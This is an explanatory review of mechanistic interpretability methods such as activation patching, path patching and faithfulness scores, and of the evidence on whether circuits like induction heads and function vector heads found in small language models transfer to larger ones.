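# Whether circuit analyses of small models transfer to large language models

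## Background: what a circuit is and how one is tested

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers choose the architecture and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers (the parameters, or weights) that determine what the network computes, and nobody writes down the resulting algorithm. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover that algorithm from the network's weights and internal activity. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation, made up of components and the connections between them, that accounts for the network's behaviour on a given task, such as repeating a phrase or recalling a capital city.

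Researchers traced the first detailed circuits of this kind in small language models. The models people use today can be thousands of times larger, and they may not do the same job in the same way. Finding out whether they do requires some knowledge of the architecture and the experiments that identify a circuit.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and begins by turning each token into a vector, a long list of numbers called its embedding. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text. Every later component adds its output to that vector. Within one layer the attention heads add theirs first and the MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) adds its own afterwards:

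stream after attention = stream before + sum of the heads' outputs

stream after the layer = stream after attention + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer adds its output to the stream, where it stays until a later component cancels it, so an attention head in layer 3 can supply information to a head in layer 25. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones.

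An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. It has two separable parts. The query and key matrices determine where the head looks: the head computes a query from the stream at the current position and a key from the stream at each position up to and including it, and the match between query and key, after normalisation, gives each position an attention weight. The weights sum to one. The value and output matrices determine what the head copies from the positions it attends to. If a(i, j) is the weight that position i gives to position j, and x(j) is the stream at position j, then

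head output at i = sum over j of a(i, j) × x(j) × W(value) × W(output)

Elhage and colleagues pointed out that one can record the attention weights from one run, hold them fixed, and study the copying part by itself as a linear map. This is useful because two heads may copy in the same way and differ only in where they attend. Separating the two parts also shows how heads combine. A head in a later layer computes its queries, keys and values from a stream that already includes the outputs of earlier heads, so an earlier head can change where a later one attends. The induction head, a copying component that recurs in the evidence on larger models, depends on this kind of combination.

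An MLP layer processes each position separately. It expands the stream at that position into a larger set of neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has dimensions, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLP layers often transform it and retrieve stored facts. MLP layers have been harder to interpret than attention, so Elhage and colleagues left them out of most of their 2021 analysis, which they called a major weakness.

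### From components to scores

After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a final matrix, the unembedding, to get one score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits, and a standard function (the softmax) converts them into probabilities. The final stream is a sum, and multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the sum of the separate products. Each logit is therefore a sum too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the decomposition, which for a token w comes to

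logit(w) = sum over heads of (head output · u) + sum over MLP layers of (MLP output · u) + embedding · u

where u is the column of the unembedding matrix that belongs to w. Every term is one component's direct effect on the score. Doing the same for a wrong answer and subtracting gives each component's contribution to the logit difference, the score for the right answer minus the score for the wrong one, and the components can then go in order of size.

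The formula leaves out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before the unembedding. Researchers usually correct for this by applying the scaling factor from the actual run to every term. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), a study of conflicting facts stored in one model, included the scaling and got a sum that matched the real logits to within 0.0001.

In an invented example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and its logit for "Paris" exceeds its logit for "Rome" by 4.0. A late head A contributes 2.5 of that difference directly, an MLP layer contributes 1.4, an early head B contributes 0.1, and the other contributions cancel out. These figures count only what each component adds directly to the output, so they can understate head B's importance. If head A attends to the right word only because of something head B added to the residual stream, head B is essential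 despite its small direct contribution. To find components like that, researchers have to intervene in the computation.

### Ablation

The crudest intervention is ablation, which switches a component off to see what the model loses. Zero ablation replaces the component's output with zeros. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how one small model picks the right name in a sentence, found that zero ablation gave noisy results. It suggested this was likely because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average output of earlier ones as a kind of constant. The study instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. This removes information that varies across those prompts, such as which name appears, and keeps what they share, such as the grammar of the sentence.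 Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on one other prompt. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), mean and resample ablation both keep the model closer to its usual range of activity than zeros or random noise do.

Ablation can make a component look less important than it was, because other components sometimes make up for the missing one, an effect known as self-repair. A small drop in performance after ablation therefore does not prove that the component contributed nothing.

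### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces a component's output with a specific alternative, which allows a narrower question. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. The first is on a clean prompt, with the internal activity saved. The second is on a corrupted prompt, similar in form but with a different right answer. The third is on the corrupted prompt again, except that one component's output comes from the clean run. The result is usually a fraction:

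share restored = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is a logit difference. A value of 0 means the patch did nothing and a value of 1 means it brought back the clean behaviour in full. In the invented example the corrupted prompt is "The Colosseum is in", on which the model favours "Rome".

| Run (all numbers invented) | Logit difference, "Paris" minus "Rome" | Share restored |
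|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 4.0 | 1 |
| Corrupted prompt | −2.0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt, with head B's output from the clean run | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| The same, but only head A receives head B's clean output | 0.7 | 0.45 |

Head B, with a direct effect of 0.1, restores half of the behaviour. The last row is a path patch, explained below.

Researchers can also run the experiment in the other direction, patching corrupted activity into a clean run, and the two directions can give different results. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains this with logic gates. If two heads carry the same information and either is enough (an OR gate), corrupting one in a clean run changes nothing, while restoring one in a corrupted run repairs the answer. If the computation needs both heads (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks the answer, and restoring only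 one does not repair it. Restoring therefore tests whether a component is sufficient, while corrupting tests whether it is necessary. A researcher who only corrupts components one at a time will tend to miss redundant ones, which is a serious problem in any model that has many of them.

Patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. Swapping the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum identifies components that process the landmark, but not those that detect that the sentence is in English or that the answer should be a place. The results also depend on how the prompt is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda tested a larger relative of GPT-2 small on factual prompts, once by adding random noise to the subject's embedding and once by swapping in another subject. Noise produced a clear peak in the importance of MLP layers around layer 16, but the peak was barely visible with swapped subjects. They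 suspect that noise pushes the network into states that don't occur in normal use, and they recommend swapping.

Researchers prefer logit differences to probabilities because of the additive structure. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to one logit might raise that token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline. The logit difference changes by 2 either way, and it is unaffected by components that raise both answers' logits equally. However, a patch that merely damages the model can also increase the logit difference by lowering the wrong answer's logit, which looks like partial recovery.

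### Path patching

Patching a head changes the input to every later component. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, changes only what one chosen component receives from another. In the invented table, sending head B's clean output to head A alone restores 0.45, compared with 0.5 when every later component receives it. Nearly all of head B's influence therefore passes through head A, so a diagram of the circuit should have an arrow from head B to head A.

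Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of routes through a network. Take a network with two layers, f and g, each of which adds its output to the stream. Its final output is

g(f(x) + x) + f(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each route from input to output: through both layers, through g alone, through f alone, and through neither. Researchers can test a claim about exactly which routes matter by feeding the clean prompt to some copies of x and the corrupted prompt to the rest. The number of routes doubles with each added layer, so for deep models they usually test edges instead, which are single connections between two components.

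### Faithfulness

Once researchers have a candidate circuit, they test it as a whole. They disrupt everything outside it, usually by mean or resample ablation, and measure how much of the full model's behaviour survives. That proportion is the circuit's faithfulness. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a common current form:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

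Faithfulness percentages from different papers are not directly comparable, because papers calculate them differently. Suppose that in the invented example a circuit of head A, head B and the MLP layer keeps a logit difference of 3.1 when all other components take their activity from the corrupted prompt. Ablating every component this way gives the corrupted run, at −2.0, so faithfulness is (3.1 + 2.0) / (4.0 + 2.0), or 0.85. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with the full model without subtracting a floor, which gives the same circuit 3.1 / 4.0, or about 0.78. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) accepted the smallest circuit to reach 85%, but measured it by patching the circuit's clean activity into a corrupted run.

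The whole network has perfect faithfulness by definition, so a faithfulness score means little without the size of the circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda would prefer 80% of performance from 1% of the components to 90% from 10%. A high score also doesn't show that the circuit contains everything relevant. If a model has two duplicate mechanisms, a circuit containing only one of them may still score well. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness, which checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both, and a test of minimality, which checks whether each part of the circuit is needed. Arora and colleagues test completeness more simply, by ablating the circuit and seeing whether the behaviour disappears.

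All of these scores are averages over a particular set of prompts, and a circuit that does well on average can fail badly on some of them. Researchers also disagree about the measure itself. Miller and colleagues found that small changes in the ablation method shift the scores, and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports cases in which a worse circuit scores higher on faithfulness than a better one.

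### What counts as small and large

Model size usually means the number of parameters. The smallest models studied are toy models like those of Elhage and colleagues, which have one or two layers and no MLP layers. The standard small model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It has about 120 million parameters and 12 layers, each with 12 heads. "Large" here means tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, well over a thousand times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Much of the evidence comes from models between these sizes, with one to ten billion parameters. Arora and colleagues worked mainly on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has eight billion parameters. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* studies models with three to four billion parameters and includes GPT-2 small only as a smaller baseline. These models are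 much larger than GPT-2 small but still far smaller than GPT-3.

One reason researchers began with small models is that they take less computation to study. Patching every head once takes 144 runs in GPT-2 small and 9,216 in GPT-3, and each run of GPT-3 takes far more computation. The number of connections grows even faster than the number of heads, from about 9,500 pairs of heads in different layers in GPT-2 small to about 42 million in GPT-3. Ferrando and colleagues call the automated method that tests connections one by one impractical for large models. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection at once, from two forward passes and one backward pass, but lose some accuracy. Another reason is that OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 and kept those of GPT-3 private.

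The other reason was scientific strategy. Even a one-layer model is a lot to take in. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the copying part of a single head, written out in full, is a table of 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues chose the simplest models they could, hoping to find patterns that would later apply to larger ones. Wang and colleagues compared their detailed study of one task in one model to biologists' use of model organisms, where work on one species leads to discoveries about others. They listed scaling the approach to larger models as a future challenge.

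## What it would mean for a circuit to transfer, and who expects it

A researcher who traces a circuit in GPT-2 small may find only some parts of it in a much larger model. Whether that counts as transfer depends on what the researcher expected to carry over. *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models of computer code, notes that the literature mostly treats this as a single yes-or-no question. The study splits the question into parts and gets different answers for them. For example, the amount of circuitry that different programming languages share varied across models, but the ranking of those amounts was consistent.

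### Five levels of transfer

For a circuit, at least five things could carry over from a small model to a large one:

- The research method transfers if the same experiments, such as activation patching, still pick out a small set of components in the larger model.
- A motif transfers if the larger model contains the same type of component, such as an induction head.
- The algorithm transfers if the motifs also feed one another in the same way.
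- The specific circuit transfers if the larger model has the full set of roles, with the same connections and similar contributions from each.
- The share of the behaviour transfers if the mechanism explains as much of the larger model's performance on the task as it did of the smaller model's.

An invented case shows how one of these can hold without another. A small model has to choose between a round and a square closing bracket in computer code. Its circuit has two heads. A "marker" head records which opening brackets already have partners. A later "opener" head uses that record to attend to the last bracket still open and copies its type into the residual stream, which raises the score of the matching closing bracket. A researcher then studies the same task in a large model.

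| Level | Small model (invented) | Large model (invented) | Carries over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research method | Patching picks out 2 heads | Patching picks out 14 heads and a few MLP layers | Yes |
| Motif | Marker head and opener head | Heads of both types | Yes |
| Algorithm | The marker head's output determines where the opener head attends | Path patching finds the same connection | Yes |
| Specific circuit | One head of each type | 3 marker heads, 9 opener heads, and 2 heads of a new type that lower the wrong bracket's score | No |
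| Share of the behaviour | Marker and opener heads reproduce 90% of the logit difference | They reproduce 35%; most of the rest comes from MLP layers that recognise common lines of code | No |

Two papers could draw opposite conclusions from these results about whether the circuit transfers. The small circuit would be a poor guide to the large model's bracket errors, because other parts of the large model mostly determine its output. The motif could also transfer without the algorithm, if the large model's opener heads found the right bracket without relying on the marker heads. Ablating the marker heads would then change nothing.

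Two recent results make such comparisons harder. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components overlap even between unrelated tasks in the same model, while circuits made of individual neurons are specific to their task. Two models that use the same components may therefore run different algorithms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a circuit traced on one variant of a task often fails on another variant in the same model. A circuit that fails in a larger model may have failed only because the prompts changed, so researchers first need to know how well it works across prompts in the original model.

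### Matching components between models

Researchers label attention heads by layer and number, for example layer 4, head 2. The layer number is meaningful because later layers build on the output of earlier ones, but the head number is arbitrary. The heads' outputs are added together, so swapping head 2 with head 7, along with their matrices, doesn't change the model's output. Elhage and colleagues also pointed out that rotating the residual stream, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, wouldn't change the model's behaviour. The individual coordinates of a residual stream vector therefore don't correspond between models either.

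Trott's *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* illustrates the problem with an imaginary paper that reports two "noun phrase heads", which link adjectives to their nouns, as heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 of Pythia-14M. (Pythia is a family of openly released models of different sizes, all trained on the same text.) If somebody retrained that model from a different random starting point, there would be no reason to expect the noun phrase heads to have the same numbers. So it is unclear what the paper has established about any other model.

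Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, draws on neuroscience. No two brains are identical, so neuroscientists compare cells by properties such as function, connections and timing. Trott proposes comparing components in two models by five such properties: their function, their depth in the model, when they emerge in training, how they interact with other components, and where they lie in the space of possible weights. Two circuits must at least share a function to count as doing the same thing, and each further match makes the identification more convincing. Induction heads do well by this standard. They have the same function in models of various sizes, emerge at similar times, tend to sit at similar relative depths, and work with a head that attends to the previous token.

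This list does not separately include how much a component matters, although Trott comes close in suggesting that we compare how behaviour changes when each circuit is knocked out. To judge transfer, we need to measure the size of the effect separately, because the large model in the bracket example has heads with the right function and connections, but they explain only a third of the result. A match between two models therefore has to cover function, connections and size of effect, and one head in a small model may correspond to a group of heads in a large one.

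Trott applied part of the scheme to previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one. Trott measured attention at 16 points in training, using nine random seeds (different starting weights) for each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. In all four sizes, these heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or roughly two billion tokens. The correlation between training curves averaged 0.99 for seeds of the same model and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed the heads slightly earlier and faster, and their best heads put more of their attention on the previous token. The heads' location was less predictable. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others.

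This is good evidence that one very simple motif recurs, at least within one family of small models. It is weaker evidence about the heads' function, because Trott measured where they attend but did not ablate them.

One objection to studying transfer is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in any new model, making it unnecessary to extrapolate from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary to describe how the circuits resemble each other and differ. Automation would also not settle whether the findings from years of manual work on small models apply to large ones.

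### The universality hypothesis and its toy test

The expectation that circuits recur is older than the work on language models. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied image-recognition networks and proposed the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They called it speculative. Their evidence, which they described as anecdotal, was that a couple of low-level features, such as neurons that detect curves, had turned up in several networks with different architectures. For proper evidence, they wrote, researchers would have to identify the same features in several layers of many models, rule out features that merely correlate with them, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them.

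The hypothesis affects what researchers should work on. Olah and colleagues compared their work to cell biology, which would make much less sense as a general science if every species' cells had completely different parts. If universality held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and use it on every model. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year". Olah and colleagues also considered intermediate cases, in which some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn others from scratch. They suggested that motifs might matter more than individual circuits in the long run, because understanding one motif helps with every circuit that contains it.

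Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested the hypothesis on networks small enough to decode completely. In the main experiment, a network received two ways of reordering five objects, a and b, and had to output the single reordering equivalent to doing both. There are 120 possible answers. According to the paper, the network converts each reordering into a matrix R, such that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two reorderings. It then scores every candidate answer c:

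score(c) = trace of R(a) × R(b) × R(c⁻¹)

Here c⁻¹ is the reordering that undoes c, and the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If c is the right answer, the three matrices multiply to the identity matrix, which has the highest possible trace.

Several sets of matrices work in this formula, and each gives the network a separate circuit. The simplest set assigns +1 to reorderings made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so it can only narrow the answer to 60 of the 120 candidates. A set of four-by-four matrices can distinguish all 120. A network can use several sets at once and add their scores.

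Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with two architectures on seven tasks of this kind and found the same algorithm every time, but the networks used different sets of matrices. Among 50 networks that differed only in their random seed, the most common number of sets was two, typically the two just described, but some networks used other sets or more than two. The networks also learned the sets in different orders. Transformers consistently used fewer sets than simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

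The paper calls this evidence for weak universality, meaning that networks share underlying principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. It counts against strong universality, the view that all similarly trained networks have the same features and circuits. In terms of the five levels, the networks shared an algorithm but not a specific circuit, even though all 50 had the same size, architecture and training data. If random seeds alone can produce such differences, a difference between one small model and one large model doesn't show that size caused it.

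Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup for reorderings of five and six objects in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded that the networks use a different algorithm. On their account, many neurons check whether a particular object can be ruled out from a particular place, and 25 such checks are enough to identify any reordering of five objects. Both teams found a common family of circuits, but they disagree about which family it is. Stander and colleagues took the disagreement as a warning that it is hard to be confident in an interpretation, even for a network with a single hidden layer.

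A similar dispute concerns modular addition, the kind of arithmetic in which 10 o'clock plus 4 hours is 2 o'clock. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported that networks with slightly different attention mechanisms learned two distinct algorithms, called the Clock and the Pizza. A Clock network adds the two inputs as angles, while a Pizza network adds them as points on a circle. The finding looked like a clear counterexample to universality. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the networks seem to differ only when neurons are examined individually, and that they all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem.

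*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) then analysed related neurons as a group in two of the original networks, one of each supposed kind. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in the group's activity, and the activity formed the same disc shape. The paper concluded that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm, and that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice.

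Whether two models count as using the same algorithm therefore depends partly on how detailed the description is. A description at the level of single neurons can make one algorithm look like two, and a very abstract description can make any two correct solutions look alike. Path patching and ablation offer some protection against these errors, because two models that share an algorithm should fail in the same way when a researcher cuts the same connection.

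### Four expectations about larger language models

Some researchers expect findings from small models to carry over for the most part. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their framework and the idea of induction heads remained "at least partially relevant" to much larger models, though they added that fully reverse engineering such models was a very long way off. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues went further in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024). They directly compared circuits for simple tasks across Pythia models of different sizes and found components filling the same roles. The heads that filled a role could change during training while the algorithm stayed the same, and both the algorithms and the types of component tended to recur in larger models. Larger models used more components, so the specific circuits differed, but this is compatible with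 most findings carrying over. The main reservation is that the team chose tasks simple enough for small models, and they hoped to see the result confirmed on more complex circuits.

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, expects the motifs to carry over but not the way a model assembles them. Xu looked for familiar types of head in three models of similar size with different training pipelines, then ablated those heads. The method worked on all three models, but the type of head that mattered most for a given task differed between them. Some heads attended to exactly the right word, but ablating them made no difference to the answer, and sometimes the model did better without them. If attention patterns are a poor guide to what a head contributes, a survey that only counts familiar patterns will overstate how much transfers.

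A more pessimistic possibility is that larger models stop relying on the mechanisms found in small ones. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task shown in the prompt's examples. They found that the two types mattered about equally for few-shot learning in their smallest model, but that few-shot learning depends mainly on function vector heads, increasingly so in larger models. Larger models still contain induction heads, so checking only for their presence would wrongly suggest that the small-model explanation held. Some function vector heads also began as induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the one that replaces it. They regard their results as a challenge to strong versions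 of universality. They attribute much of their disagreement with earlier work to that work's use of token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) argues that the other views put too much weight on size. Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value matrices. Venkatesh found that circuits in a family of models with this design were concentrated in far fewer heads than circuits in Pythia, which gives each head its own matrices, and that attention design predicted concentration better than parameter count did. Sharing could plausibly explain this result, since disrupting one shared set of matrices affects every head that uses it. But the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, and Venkatesh acknowledges that isolating the effect of sharing would require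 matched models trained with and without it.

### Where the expectations conflict

These positions often concern different levels, so they conflict less than they appear to, and the remaining disagreements are factual. For example, Tigges and colleagues could be right that an algorithm recurs across one model family while Yin and Steinhardt are right that another mechanism becomes less important as models grow.

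Researchers disagree about whether familiar motifs keep their connections and their importance in larger models. Tigges and colleagues expect that the same types of head will usually perform the same functions, while Xu expects that a different type may contribute most. Researchers can settle this for a given task by ablating each type of head and tracing its connections in both models.

The share of the behaviour that a mechanism explains may also change as models grow. If it falls, the rest of the behaviour might come from extra copies of the same mechanism or from something new. If it comes from extra copies, the small-model account would still be correct but would leave out some of the parts, whereas a new mechanism would mean that the account no longer explains the behaviour.

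It is also unclear how much of any difference comes from size. To find out, researchers need families of models that vary in size while the data and architecture stay fixed, pairs that vary in architecture while size stays fixed, and several random seeds of each.

Almost all the direct comparisons use tasks that small models can do. Small models have no circuit to compare for abilities that appear only in larger models, so at most the method and perhaps some motifs could carry over.

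## Induction heads and in-context learning in large models

Researchers have looked for the induction head in large models more often than any other motif from small models. Elhage and colleagues described it in 2021, in two-layer models without MLP layers. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) then proposed that such heads might be responsible for most in-context learning (the ability to use the prompt without changing the weights) in large models. Researchers have since found induction heads in models of many sizes and families. The proposal about their importance has held up less well, largely because "in-context learning" covers two abilities that depend on different heads.

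### The mechanism in two steps

Suppose a model reads "Mira Okafor sang and Mira", where each word is one token. "Okafor" is a good guess for the next token because it followed "Mira" earlier. Two attention heads in different layers are enough to make that guess, even if the name never occurred in training.

| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mira | nothing useful |
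| 2 | Okafor | "the token before me was Mira" |
| 3 | sang | "the token before me was Okafor" |
| 4 | and | "the token before me was sang" |
| 5 | Mira | "the token before me was and" |

Suppose a sequence has "Mira" at positions 1 and 5 and "Okafor" at position 2. At each position, a previous-token head attends to the position before and copies that token's identity into the residual stream. In a later layer, an induction head at position 5 computes its query from the current token, "Mira", and its keys from what the previous-token head wrote. The query matches the key at position 2, where the previous-token head wrote "Mira", so the induction head attends there. Its value and output matrices then copy "Okafor", which raises that token's logit. A one-layer model cannot do this because the induction head depends on the output of a head in an earlier layer.

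Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a random sequence of tokens that repeats. It must attend to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching), and its output must raise that token's logit (copying). Random tokens rule out help from familiar phrases. The usual induction score measures the first property. For a sequence of s random tokens followed by a second copy, with a(i, j) again standing for the attention weight that position i gives to position j,

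induction score = 1/(s − 1) × sum over i from 1 to s − 1 of a(s + i, i + 1)

With four random tokens, repeated once, a perfect head would attend from position 5 to position 2, from 6 to 3 and from 7 to 4. If the actual weights were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score would be their average, 0.8. Yin and Steinhardt compute nearly the same average, using 50 random tokens and 1,000 sequences. Researchers can also use the score to check that previous-token heads and induction heads work together. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), a study of models with 127 million parameters, removing both previous-token heads cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

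The score doesn't measure copying, so it can count heads that attend to the right token but don't copy it. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that produced them, got worse results from a measure of attention alone than from one that included the head's value and output matrices.

### How widely the heads occur

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and saw induction heads form early in models of every size, provided they had more than one layer. Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and found about the same induction scores at all sizes. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) reports induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and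 the highest score was 0.98. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) reports prefix-matching heads for spoken input too, with a distribution similar to that for text.

The motif therefore transfers well, but it is harder to say whether larger models assemble it in the same two steps. Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, slightly scaled down one token's input vector and measured how much the residual stream changed at every later position. When a sequence of 64 random tokens is repeated, induction produces a peak 63 positions after the altered token, where the model predicts that token again. The peak appeared in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2 XL, but it built up gradually over the middle layers, smoothly in GPT-2 XL and erratically in Llama. In Gemma, MLP layers contributed about as much to it as attention did, although the original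 account has no MLP layers. Luick treats the exact circuit in such models as an open problem.

Some induction heads in larger models also do more than the two-step account requires. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, a simple induction head has no basis for choosing between "Antonio" and "Francisco" at the next "San". Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, built sequences with this problem by repeating the same few tokens in several different orders. In Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, and in four models from other series, induction heads in later layers learned over the course of the prompt to attend to the token that had followed in the matching context, while those in earlier layers did not.

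The team then ablated a previous-token head in Qwen2.5-1.5B and measured the effect on an induction head in the next layer. The induction head still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, although on the simple account it should have lost the ability to find them. However, it could hardly pick out the ones from the right context any more. Presumably other heads were still supplying the previous token, while the ablated head carried information about the wider context. The heads have recognisable roles, but the connections between them are more complex than in a two-layer model.

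The induction heads are clearly important, at least for predicting these sequences. When Saanum and colleagues ablated all of them, the performance of the two smaller Qwen2.5 models fell to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect.

### The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning

Researchers measure in-context learning in two ways. One is few-shot learning: the prompt contains several examples of a task, and the score is the model's accuracy on a new case. The other compares how well the model predicts tokens early and late in ordinary text:

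token-loss difference = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Loss is the model's prediction error, so a positive difference means the extra text helped. Olsson and colleagues chose this second measure because it doesn't depend on which tasks are chosen, though they acknowledged that it doesn't isolate specific behaviours.

They hypothesized that induction heads, including "fuzzy" ones that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, produce most of this improvement in large models. Much of the evidence came from training. Early on, models go through an abrupt change, visible as a bump in the training loss, during which induction heads form and most of the token-loss difference appears. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads could form earlier or later, the improvement shifted to match. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced the difference.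 They also found induction heads that seemed to do more abstract things than copying, and argued that because many measurements change smoothly from small models to large ones, the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same.

They were careful about how far this went, and graded the evidence themselves:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
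| Induction heads contribute some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute the majority | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The claim that attracted the most attention is in the bottom right corner of the table, where the evidence is weakest. If two things appear at the same time in training, one may cause the other, or both may depend on something else the model learns then. Later papers often repeated the claim without the evidence grade and applied it to few-shot learning.

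### Function vectors

The main rival explanation of in-context learning originated in work on large models. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that reads several examples of a task forms an internal representation of the task itself. They used more than 40 simple tasks, such as giving a word's opposite or a country's capital.

The method is a form of activation patching. For each head, the researchers average its output at the last token over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" might go with "tall" and "big" with "cold", which leaves the model unable to work out the task. Finally, they substitute the head's average output from the intact prompts and see whether the right answer becomes more likely:

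function vector score = P(right answer, shuffled prompt with the head's average patched in) − P(right answer, shuffled prompt)

For example, if the patch raised the probability of "small" as the opposite of "big" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head would score 0.06. The researchers average the scores over prompts and tasks and select the highest-scoring heads. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

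Adding this one vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model made the model perform the task on a prompt with no examples. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples.

| Model | Parameters | Heads in the sum | No examples | No examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 6 billion | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% |
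| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 | 70 billion | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% |

Todd and colleagues also tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and found consistent results. The vector also works outside the format it came from. When they added the antonym vector to GPT-J as it completed a sentence beginning 'The word "x", means', the model produced the opposite of the word 55% of the time, compared with 1.5% without the vector. The effect is much weaker when the vector is added at a late layer, which suggests that the vector triggers a computation in the layers that follow and does not contain the answer itself. Working at the same time, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) similarly concluded in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* that the model compresses the examples into a single vector, which determines the output together with the new question.

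The heads behind function vectors attend mainly to the answers in the examples. An induction head would often do the same, since each answer follows the same separator, such as a colon. But Todd and colleagues found that not all function vector heads show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens. That left open whether the two types of head were different, and which of them few-shot learning depends on.

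### Comparing the two types of head

Yin and Steinhardt tried to answer both questions. They studied seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B, and calculated both scores for every head. They used 26 of their 45 tasks to find function vector heads and tested the heads on the other 19.

The top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function vector score had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models, and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. Function vector heads are also in slightly deeper layers than induction heads. The two scores are still related, since in most models a typical head of either type ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score.

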